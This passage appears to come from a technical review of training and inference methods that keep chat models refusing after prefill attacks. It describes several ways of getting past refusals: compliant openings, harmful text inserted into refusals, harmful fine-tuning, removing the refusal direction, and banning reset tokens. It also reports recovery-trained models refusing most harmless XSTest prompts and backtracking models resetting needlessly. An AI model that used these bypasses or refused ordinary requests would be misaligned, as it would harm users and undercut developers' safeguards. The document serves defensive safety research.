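Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as an expert's choice, it first multiplies the odds by six, so a losing pull doubles them. In one run, a model that reasoned this way pulled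 arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and arm 1 was best. In each of three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it settled mostly on arm 1.

A language model can make the same error with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A human writer would usually have written that name only if it were correct, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author.

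Douglas and colleagues also identify a related error about who will write the rest. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time. If players choose at random, only a third of the winning games start with a diamond, because most players who start with one later choose a heart and lose. A model trained to imitate those winning games therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow it with two more and win. If the model is then trained repeatedly on its own winning games, the share rises to a half, two thirds, four fifths and so on, approaching 100%. They prove that this kind of retraining also removes the first error.

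Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's action and samples its own, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the loss applies only to the model's prediction of that action. The data look much like DAgger's but are collected for a different reason. DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at copying the expert, whereas a model that lacks the expert's knowledge keeps wrongly treating its own actions as evidence however much data it has. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the live expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer follows from the model's action.

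Their analysis does not directly cover an opening that someone else inserts into the model's turn, but it suggests checking whether the hidden fact influenced what the author wrote. An attacker writes a compliant opening whether or not the request is acceptable, so the opening is not evidence that it is. A model should therefore ignore the opening when judging whether the request is acceptable, just as it should if it had written the opening itself by chance. By contrast, Setlur and colleagues took their openings from attempts that had reached a correct answer, so those openings are evidence about how to solve the problem, and a model is right to build on them. Both conclusions are inferred from the theory, not from experiments on chat models.

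Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden fact. Prefill attacks succeed even on plainly harmful requests, although this expectation might suggest that such requests would protect a model from a compliant opening. The attacks may work because the model is uncertain about which kind of character is answering, which the request alone doesn't reveal.

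Chat models may also handle their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models make more confident predictions when continuing their own responses than when continuing another model's. The base models they tested showed no such difference. A theory that models treat all earlier text alike is therefore too simple for chat models.

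### When the opening counts toward the loss

The earlier example with 2 million responses also shows how much loss masking matters. The table assumes that the model fits the data exactly.

| | Before splicing | Spliced, opening masked | Spliced, opening unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the opening | 0.105% | 0.105% | 0.210% |
| Model complies after the opening | 95.2% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
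| Model does both | 0.100% | 0.050% | 0.100% |

With the mask, the chance of a harmful response that starts this way falls by half. The chance hardly changes without it, because the model stops half the time after such an opening but produces the opening twice as often. Both trained models comply 47.6% of the time when an attacker supplies the opening, so a developer who tested only against prefill attacks could miss the increase in bad openings.

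The same principle works outside chat responses. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applies it to pretraining documents by removing dangerous passages from the loss but leaving them in the context. The model learns to predict the safe text around these passages, which requires it to partly understand them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two models trained on documents containing a made-up marker word, one with the marker masked and one with it unmasked. After further training on risky advice, the model trained with the marker masked was markedly safer, but the researchers don't know why.

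Masking the opening, which removes its words from the loss, doesn't stop it from affecting later predictions. Yuan and colleagues scattered plausible but wrong words through a training text, which made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Masking the wrong words undid none of this damage. Keeping every word in the loss and marking the wrong ones in the input undid about 40% of it. By analogy, masking keeps a model from learning to write harmful openings but doesn't indicate which text to distrust, and an attacker's opening isn't marked at deployment.

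### What shared parameters add

Suppose a model is just a lookup table, with a separate row of next-token probabilities for every possible context. Training it to refuse after "Step 1: Choose" changes the rows for contexts that begin with the burglary request and those words. The row for the request alone stays the same, so the model is exactly as likely as before to begin with "Step". The rows for "Step 1: Pick" don't change either. The training helps only by making a response that happens to reach "Step 1: Choose" more likely to end in a refusal.

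For such a table, reinforcement learning could still have indirect effects if the model also trains on responses that it begins itself, because learning to finish from a certain point makes the choices leading there more rewarding. Setlur and colleagues use this to construct a case in which training with openings succeeds and standard reinforcement learning almost certainly fails. The model learns the last steps of a solution first, then the steps before them, until it needs no opening. They also prove that adding problems with openings to the ordinary problems doesn't change the best solution to the ordinary ones. But the proof assumes all openings come from correct solutions, so it doesn't cover harmful or mistaken ones.

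In back-generalization, training a model only on problems with openings improves its performance on problems without them. Setlur and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a table, which stores the predictions for each context separately. It happens in neural networks because the same weights produce the predictions for every context. The loss specifies only what should follow the openings in the data, so how predictions change in other contexts depends on the network's internal structure.

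Such changes can extend to questions unrelated to the training data. In an older experiment, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated misconceptions. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. The researchers think the model had learned a general representation of truthful authors in pretraining and that fine-tuning made the model use it more widely. However, "no" is often the right answer in this set of questions, which could explain some of the gain. On a different set of misconceptions, human judges found that the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

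If recovery examples strengthen a general representation of a cautious author, the model should also become less likely to start a harmful answer. If they teach only a local rule about switching to a refusal, the model's first words should stay much the same. The loss on the recovery examples could be low in either case.

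## How are models trained to refuse after a harmful opening?

Qi and colleagues built their recovery examples from triplets (*x*, *h*, *r*), where *x* is a harmful request, *h* a harmful response to it and *r* a refusal. They put *r* directly after the first *k* tokens of *h* and excluded those *k* tokens from the loss.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues started with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which already had safety training. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing set of adversarial tests, and made sure none appeared in their evaluation sets. The chat model wrote the refusals. To get the harmful responses, they fine-tuned a copy of the model until it complied.

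Half the time, *k* is 0 and the model trains on an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, *k* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The burglary example has *k* = 3. The full objective adds ordinary requests *x′* with helpful answers *y′*:

L(θ) = α · E[ − log P_θ(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ − log P_θ(y′ | x′) ]

The weight α is 0.2, so each update uses 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones. The ordinary requests come from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and their answers come from the chat model before this training. Including them preserves the model's old behavior on harmless requests. Training takes only 160 updates and passes over the safety examples ten times, so each harmful request appears about five times with an opening and five times without.

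The table shows how often the model continued harmfully after openings of different lengths.

| Harmful tokens in the opening | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The openings in this test came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and those in training from a jailbroken Llama, so the model had learned more than to refuse after text in one style. Its KL divergence from the base model also rose on the later tokens of harmful answers, where it had been low, so the safety training now affected more of the response.

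Qi and colleagues checked whether the model was still useful by having an automatic judge compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests. The Llama model won 51.8% of the comparisons before the training and 49.5% after.

Because *k* is random, the cut often falls in the middle of a sentence, and the refusal starts without a period before it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not coherent language, but they want to cover cases that ordinary safety data leaves out. The abrupt break also makes practical sense because an attacker can end an opening at any token, and a model that had learned to start refusing only between sentences would first have to finish the harmful sentence. Methods that let a model discard the opening avoid this awkward transition.

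Another objection is that the developer has to create and store harmful answers for the training data. Masking keeps the model from learning to write them, and the amount of text is small, at 256 answers each cut off after at most 100 tokens, but several later methods need even less.

### Fine-tuning can still undo the training

Anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both the original chat model and the recovery-trained one on the same data, then compared how often each answered harmful requests.

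| Data for the later fine-tuning | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples that present the model as absolutely obedient | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
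| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery examples helped most when the later training data was harmless. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data damages safety because its answers begin differently from the chat model's. The chat model assigns a very high probability to starting its answer to a normal request with a stock phrase, such as an offer to help, but summaries and database queries start directly with the content. This mismatch produces large updates at the first few tokens, which may also disturb the refusals that begin there. For both the summaries and the database queries, most of the damage occurred in the first ten of more than 600 updates. A recovery-trained model can still refuse after its first words go wrong, which may be why it held up better.

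When the later data was harmful, recovery training slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it. For this case, Qi and colleagues tried a different loss that resists changes to the first five tokens. It multiplies each token's gradient by

w_t = 2σ(β_t · Δ_t), with Δ_t = log P_aligned(y_t) − log P_θ(y_t)

Here P_aligned is the probability the model gave the token before fine-tuning, P_θ is its current probability, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When fine-tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the weight drops to about 0.0002 with β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, so training barely raises the probability any further. With β = 0.1, the value from the sixth token on, the weight is still 0.77.

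With this loss, fine-tuning the original model on the 100 harmful examples led to an attack success rate of only 4.6%. The rate for the recovery-trained model was 5.2%, and combining the two techniques brought no consistent benefit. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can require this loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid the protection by using the ordinary one.

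### Training the turn at every position

Each recovery example contains a single turn, after token *k*. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds a second term to the loss, which trains the switch to a refusal at every position in a harmful response. If *s* is the word that starts a refusal, the loss for one example has the form

L(θ) = − log P_θ(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) − Σₜ log P_θ(s | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

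DeRTa, short for decoupled refusal training, uses two loss terms. The first is the same as in a recovery example and teaches the model to write a whole refusal. The second teaches only the switch from harmful text to a refusal, but a 200-token harmful response provides 200 positions at which to train it.

Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on harmful openings alone reduced the success rate of one attack, which asks the model to complete a harmful answer, from 90.5% to 25.0%. With ordinary safety training, only 20% of the refusal words in safe responses came after the start. With the second term, 22.3% of responses had refusal words after the 30th token. A late refusal is better than none, but any earlier tokens the model wrote may already be harmful.

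Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, therefore pay attention to when the turn comes. They train on preference pairs that reward an early turn. In DPO, the loss for a preferred response *a* and a rejected response *b* is

L(θ) = − log σ( β · [ log( P_θ(a | x) / P₀(a | x) ) − log( P_θ(b | x) / P₀(b | x) ) ] )

where P₀ is the model before training and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. Suppose both responses begin with the same ten harmful tokens, after which *a* refuses and *b* goes on for another fifty before it does. The ten shared tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel out. The first token that affects the loss is the one where *a* turns and *b* does not, so the pair trains exactly that choice. It leaves the harmful start as likely as before, except through the weights that all positions share. If *a* refuses from its first word instead, nothing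 cancels, and training also makes the harmful start less likely.

Training on a recovery example only raises the probability of a refusal, whereas training on a preference pair also lowers the probability of the harmful text the model would otherwise have written. That text enters the loss with the opposite sign, so the model learns to avoid it.

### Copying the model's own first word

A model that refuses reliably without an opening already knows how its response should begin. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use this knowledge as the target. Consistency training makes a model behave the same way on two versions of an input, here a harmful request with and without an opening. They compute what the model would predict as the first token with no opening, then train it to make the same prediction throughout the opening:

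L(θ) = (1/k) · Σⱼ KL( P₀(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x, o₁, …, oⱼ) ) + 0.1 · L_refusal

The opening has tokens *o*₁ to *o*_k, and *j* runs from 0 to *k* − 1. If the model would start its answer to the burglary request with "I" 95% of the time, training pushes the probability of "I" toward 95% after "Step", after "Step 1:" and so on. This resembles the second term of DeRTa, except that the target is the model's own prediction instead of a fixed word. Gautam and colleagues added the extra term L_refusal, an ordinary loss on complete refusals, to stop the model from becoming compliant everywhere.

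The main term trains the model only to begin a refusal. That may be enough, because even base models usually finish a refusal once it has begun. The method also doesn't require full harmful answers. Gautam and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse to write 23 openings for each harmful request, based on the kinds Struppek and colleagues had tested.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much an opening raises the compliance rate. On 50 new pairs of requests and openings, this increase fell from 52 percentage points to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to 0 for Gemma-3-27B. A model can score 0 and still comply with harmful requests, for example if it answers 40% of them with or without an opening. The Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%. They did not test whether the model refused harmless requests more often.

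Other forms of consistency training compare the network's internal activations instead of its predictions. These work well against some attacks that change the request, but they failed here. One of them left the increase in compliance at 50 points for Llama and raised it to 80 for Gemma. The opening comes after the request, so it can affect only the predictions made from that point onward. The activations on the request are identical with and without the opening, so a loss that compares them has nothing to correct.

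Training without harmful openings may still give some protection against them. In a separate test on Gemma-3-27B, consistency training on ordinary jailbreak prompts, which disguise or reframe a harmful request, cut the increase in compliance from 52 to 34 points. Training on the openings was far more effective.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

All of these methods place the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues showed that harmful text inserted into a refusal can also redirect a model, so they tested whether training on openings helps against such insertions too.

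They compared three ways of further training the Llama-2 chat model. The first used plain refusals. The second used refusals after harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues did, but every opening was 50 tokens long. For the third, they inserted 50 harmful tokens into a refusal, discarded the rest of it, and trained the model to restart the refusal from the beginning.

The places for the insertion were not random. For each example, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 positions and kept the one where the model was most inclined to go on with the harmful text. They scored each position τ by

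Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

H is the average log-probability, per token, of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for whichever of four short refusal phrases is most likely under the model. Suppose H is −0.5 and R is −3.0 at one position, while H is −1.0 and R is −1.5 at another. The scores, H − R, are 2.5 and 0.5, so training uses the first position. The idea for the search comes from adversarial training, in which a model practices on the inputs it currently handles worst.

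The table gives the attack success rates for 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Further training on | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Qi and colleagues tested their model only against the original model. The first two rows add the missing comparison and show that the improvement comes from the harmful text before the refusal, not from extra training on refusals.

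Training on openings also helped against insertions, but left attack success rates of 18 to 34%. Training on insertions reduced those rates to between 3 and 6% and protected against openings about as well. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. For Gemma-2-9B, insertion training again worked much better against insertions, with rates of 0.3 to 6.6%, but it was worse against openings of every length. For 100-token openings, for example, the rate was 29.2%, compared with 22.6% after training on openings.

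After insertion training, the Llama-2 model was still more than three times as likely to fail when 100 harmful tokens opened the response as when they came partway through a refusal. This may be because a model that has already begun a refusal can return to it, whereas after a harmful opening it has to start one. Lyu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their measure of attack success is rough. They let the model write 50 tokens and count an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appears. This counts a model as safe if it gives 40 tokens of instructions and then apologizes, and as unsafe if it produces nonsense or changes the subject. The rates are therefore not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge. They also didn't compare against a version with insertions at random positions, so it's unclear how much the search for the worst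 position contributes.

### Safety training without harmful openings

Another approach changes how the network represents refusal, without including openings in the training. Many models appear to depend heavily on a single "refusal direction". Researchers estimate it by taking the difference between the network's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations usually stops the model from refusing.

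Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, want refusal to survive such a loss. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a fault makes it deny access instead of granting it. Their training runs in ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction whose removal disables refusal, and then fine-tune the model on ordinary refusals while removing that direction and all the earlier ones. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, each activation *h* becomes

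h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

The model can lower its loss only by learning another way to refuse. In the trained Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful requests it answered only from 0% to 1%.

Coalson and Hong then tested the models with prefills taken from the first 5 to 25 tokens of sentences that agree to the request, so they contained less harmful detail than those of Qi and colleagues. Averaged over five models and all prefill lengths, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% for two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, which had never been trained on a response with a compliant opening.

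Llama-3-8B, however, still complied in 83.5 to 87.5% of cases, even though it had the lowest average attack success rate of the five models, 0.5%, against six attacks that rewrite or disguise the request. Resistance to such attacks is evidently a poor predictor of what a model does after a compliant opening. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefills.

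They also trained the five models on recovery examples for comparison. FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it, succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 82% of the time both before and after this training. The attack suppressed the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction while the model was answering, the success rate dropped to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Recovery examples had not given this model a second way to refuse, but they seem to have done so in the other three models for which Coalson and Hong tried removing the direction. In Llama-3-8B, for example, removing it led to harmful answers 92.5% of the time before recovery training but only 9% afterward.

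### Refusing harmless requests

The same comparison revealed a much larger drawback than the 2.3-point drop in win rate that Qi and colleagues found. Coalson and Hong gave each model 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An example would be asking how to kill a process on a computer. The table shows how many of the 50 prompts each model answered, along with the average ASR of the six attacks on the request.

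| Model | XSTest prompts answered, before → after recovery training | Average ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% → 30% | 14.2% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% → 26% | 10.9% → 2.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% → 40% | 40.9% → 2.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% → 100% | 47.5% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% → 98% | 28.5% → 9.0% |

Three of the five models refused most of the harmless prompts. Even with only 50 prompts, drops of 42 to 72 percentage points are far too large to be chance. Yet all five models still answered more than 95% of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca requests. Recovery training had mixed in ordinary requests like these. It paired clearly harmful requests with refusals and clearly harmless ones with answers, but included no borderline examples to teach the models where to draw the line. A test on ordinary requests, like the one Qi and colleagues used, would miss the problem.

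Other damage to the models suggests that the training settings were part of the cause. Conversation quality scores fell in four of the models, and Llama-3-8B's dropped from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Gemma-2-9B still answered every XSTest prompt, but its score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. Where no finished model was available, Coalson and Hong trained one with the settings recommended by the method's inventors, Qi and colleagues, who had worked them out on Llama-2.

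One remedy is to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training data. Coalson and Hong did this for their own method, using 200 XSTest prompts that they kept separate from the test, and consider it critical for preventing blanket refusals. Their models answered 80% of the test prompts on average. Recovery training had no such examples, so the comparison with it is uneven. A developer can also give harmless requests more weight in training. When Coalson and Hong raised this weight from 0 to 2 in their method, the share of harmless requests that Gemma-2-2B answered rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while its average attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

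More recent results indicate that a model can learn to refuse after compliant openings without refusing many more harmless requests. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defend models against people who edit the weights to remove the refusal direction. One of the four terms in their loss uses the method of Qi and colleagues, but with a short phrase of agreement as the opening instead of part of a harmful answer. They draw the phrase anew for every request at every step, so the developer doesn't have to write or store harmful answers. The model writes the refusals itself, and another term trains it on its own answers to harmless requests.

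On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after a compliant opening fell from 0.101 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests, including XSTest prompts, rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The six rival defenses were at a disadvantage in this test because none of them trained on openings. The low rate of over-refusal results from the whole loss, not only the term for openings.

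A model trained to refuse while an adversary disturbs its activations had the lowest harm score after harmful openings, at 0.002. But 13.5% of its responses were not well-formed text, and only 83% addressed the question, compared with 99.5% for the model of Brugere and colleagues.

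## Can a model discard a harmful opening instead of writing on from it?

A model trained on recovery examples can break off a harmful answer, but the harmful part stays in the response above the refusal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token when they break off. The software running the model then deletes the token and everything before it in the response, so the user gets only what follows. The model still has the deleted text in its context while it writes the rest.

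### Training with a reset token

Each example starts from a request *x*, a safe response *y*⁺ and an unsafe response *y*⁻. A safety classifier checks randomly chosen openings of *y*⁻ until it finds one that is already unsafe. If the opening were too short, it would contain no sign of harm, and if it were too long, the model would learn to reset late. For the burglary request, an example could consist of "Step 1: Choose", the reset token and "I cannot fulfill your request." The loss is

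L(θ) = − log P_θ(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P_θ(y⁺ | x)

The loss excludes the unsafe opening but includes the reset token and the safe response. Its second term trains the model to give the safe response directly when there is no opening.

After this stage, Llama-3-8B reset in 66.7% of responses when it was given a compliant opening, but in only 0.2% of its responses to harmful requests when it wrote the opening itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a round of DPO with two kinds of preference pair. The first kind trains the model to reset instead of continuing. Its preferred response is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and its rejected response is the complete unsafe answer. In the second kind, the preferred response is a plain safe answer, and the rejected response begins safely, resets and then turns unsafe.

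Training started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B and used about 1,400 safety pairs and 12,300 general ones. The table compares the results with those of models trained on the same data without resets.

| Share of unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, without → with resets | Gemma-2-2B, without → with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 5.2% → 1.5% | 10.8% → 6.1% |
| Short compliant opening | 85.0% → 2.6% | 50.4% → 11.6% |
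| Long prompt that disguises the request | 84.0% → 37.0% | 82.0% → 60.0% |
| Prompt optimized to prevent a reset | 73.0% → 21.0% | 82.0% → 27.5% |

The trained Llama model reset in 49.9% of its responses to harmful requests, but the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of those requests, so most of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. The preference pairs may be part of the cause, because they penalize an unnecessary reset only if the text after it is unsafe.

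On harmful requests, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced the server's useful output by 12%. Zhang and colleagues could avoid most of this slowdown by making the reset token slightly less likely, with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, but the tests did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Removing only the harmful part

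Deleting the whole response makes sense if the model should have refused, but it throws away useful text if a long answer contains only one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE* ("backtracking for safety"), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model produces a backtrack token, repeats the passage word for word, produces a replace token and writes a safe version, after which it can continue the answer. Separate tokens for different kinds of violation, such as racism or sexism, let a provider adjust how the model handles each.

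The training data included 128,000 question-and-answer pairs in which Gemma 2 27B wrote harmful passages and their corrections. The repeated passage is a training target, so the model is trained to write harmful text, but only after a backtrack token.

For their main test, Sel and colleagues wrote 100 openings that begin helpfully and then turn toxic. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully after 52% of them, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 9% for the BSAFE version. The comparison may not apply to reset tokens, because Sel and colleagues attribute their reset method to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples don't contain a reset token. Scores on two mathematics tests hardly changed, but Sel and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

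In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) reported that a model trained on the BSAFE data won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They built new examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model they were about to train, which raised the win rate to 49.4%. They also replaced the repetition with a command to delete the last *X* tokens. The software holds back a small amount of text so that it can delete tokens before the user sees them.

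They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model judged each response. A response earned 1 if it was harmless or if the model removed the harmful part, −0.2 for a poor correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and −1 for harm with no attempt to remove it. Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the success rate of attacks that insert harmful material after a harmless beginning fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same, but again there was no measure of over-refusal.

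### Reinserting the assistant header

Deletion depends on the model detecting the harm while it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) instead has the software check the response at regular intervals, without changing the model's weights. The check uses the assistant header, the part of the chat template that opens the assistant's turn. Refusals in safety training usually come directly after this header, so the model has learned to decide there whether to refuse.

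At each check, the software temporarily copies the response and adds a new header to the end of the copy. In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the response continues. In the "probe" version, the model writes nothing, and a simple classifier reads the network's activations at the header. This takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is.

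The probes distinguished harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy on new examples. Classifiers that read the last token of the response did worse. The activations at the header became easier to separate as the response went on, probably because a longer response contains more evidence of harm.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens on versions of Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Ministral, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They reported refusal rates, not attack success rates. Without a defense, a 25-token opening reduced refusals to below 10% on one set of harmful requests. The probe version kept them near 100% at every opening length. The table gives the ranges for Gemma-2-9B across four sets of requests after 500-token openings.

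| Defense | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Rethinking version | 79.2–93.6% |
| Probe version | 99.7–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepts prefills but doesn't expose its activations, so only the rethinking version was possible. It refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens and 0 to 15% after longer harmful openings. Adding another assistant message, which acted as a new header, raised the refusal rate to at least 90%.

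A GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote both the harmful examples used to train the probes and the openings used to test them, so the probes may have succeeded partly by recognizing that model's style. Later tests with openings from a different model suggest that this was not the main reason.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Those tests come from *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), which studies how an opening changes a model's internal signals. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how activations inside a network affect the words it will produce. They found directions in the activations linked to refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a direction linked to words such as "illegal" and "harmful". They then measured how many standard deviations each signal was from its average for harmless requests.

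In successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal score in one layer fell from 1.57 at the start of a short opening to 0.72 at its end, then averaged 0.23 while the model wrote its continuation. The harm score fell much less, from 1.55 to 1.30, and then averaged 1.15. The model apparently still detected the harm after losing most of its tendency to refuse.

J-Anchor changes the activations as the model runs. It reads both scores at the assistant header, before the opening, and sets a target for each refusal direction *i*:

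target_i = ρ · max(refusal score_i at the header, harm score at the header)

The multiplier ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the scores are 3.5 and 3.4 and ρ is 3, the target is 10.5. If the refusal score during the opening is then 1.5, J-Anchor adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it by 9. The target is well above the original level, although Yang and colleagues call this restoration. After the opening, J-Anchor intervenes only if the score falls below its value at the header.

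J-Anchor turns on only when the scores at the header pass a threshold, so that it doesn't interfere with harmless requests. Without this threshold, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 87% to 43%.

The next table compares J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment. Attack success rates are for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The last two columns show the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused, according to two judges.

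| Model and defense | ASR, short opening | ASR, 500 tokens | Refused, WildGuard | Refused, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Rethinking | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| Probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, none | 82.7% | 92.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Rethinking | 0.0% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 18.8% |
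| Probe | 4.8% | 8.9% | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, none | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Rethinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Probe | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

All three defenses stopped most attacks at both depths. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, was harder to protect. On that model, J-Anchor still failed on 11.5% of requests after 500 tokens, while the probe version stopped every attack.

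The effect on harmless requests is less certain. By WildGuard's labels, the probe version refuses far more XSTest prompts than J-Anchor on Gemma and Qwen, but by DeepSeek's labels it refuses slightly fewer on all three models. The figures for the rethinking version are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues checked responses to harmless requests against a broader list of refusal phrases than responses to harmful ones. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues had reported much lower refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B, 0.4% with the probe and 6.2% with rethinking, but they counted only the refusals their checks triggered, not those the model gave anyway.

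It is also unclear whether J-Anchor always works by restoring refusal. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions reduced attack success to 0.3%, so any disturbance of that size may disrupt a harmful answer. In the other models, between a third and four-fifths of attacks still succeeded when the activations were pushed in random directions.

J-Anchor's gate switches on or stays off at the header, so it can miss requests that become harmful gradually. In 100 conversations that led up to a harmful request over several turns and added a 500-token opening, the gate switched on in 84, and one of these ended in a harmful answer. It stayed off in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

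### Who controls generation?

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware controls the software around it, so they can keep the text that a reset would have deleted. After a prefill attack, though, this text is mostly the opening they supplied, and the model still goes on to refuse. They can also ban the reset token, which is more serious because the model then has to continue without it.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues made the reset token far less likely by subtracting 20 from its logit. The share of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the model trained without resets. Sel, Keshava and colleagues found a larger effect when they banned their deletion tokens: the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the original model's 24%. Both tests used harmful requests without openings, so they don't show how well prefill attacks would work with these tokens suppressed.

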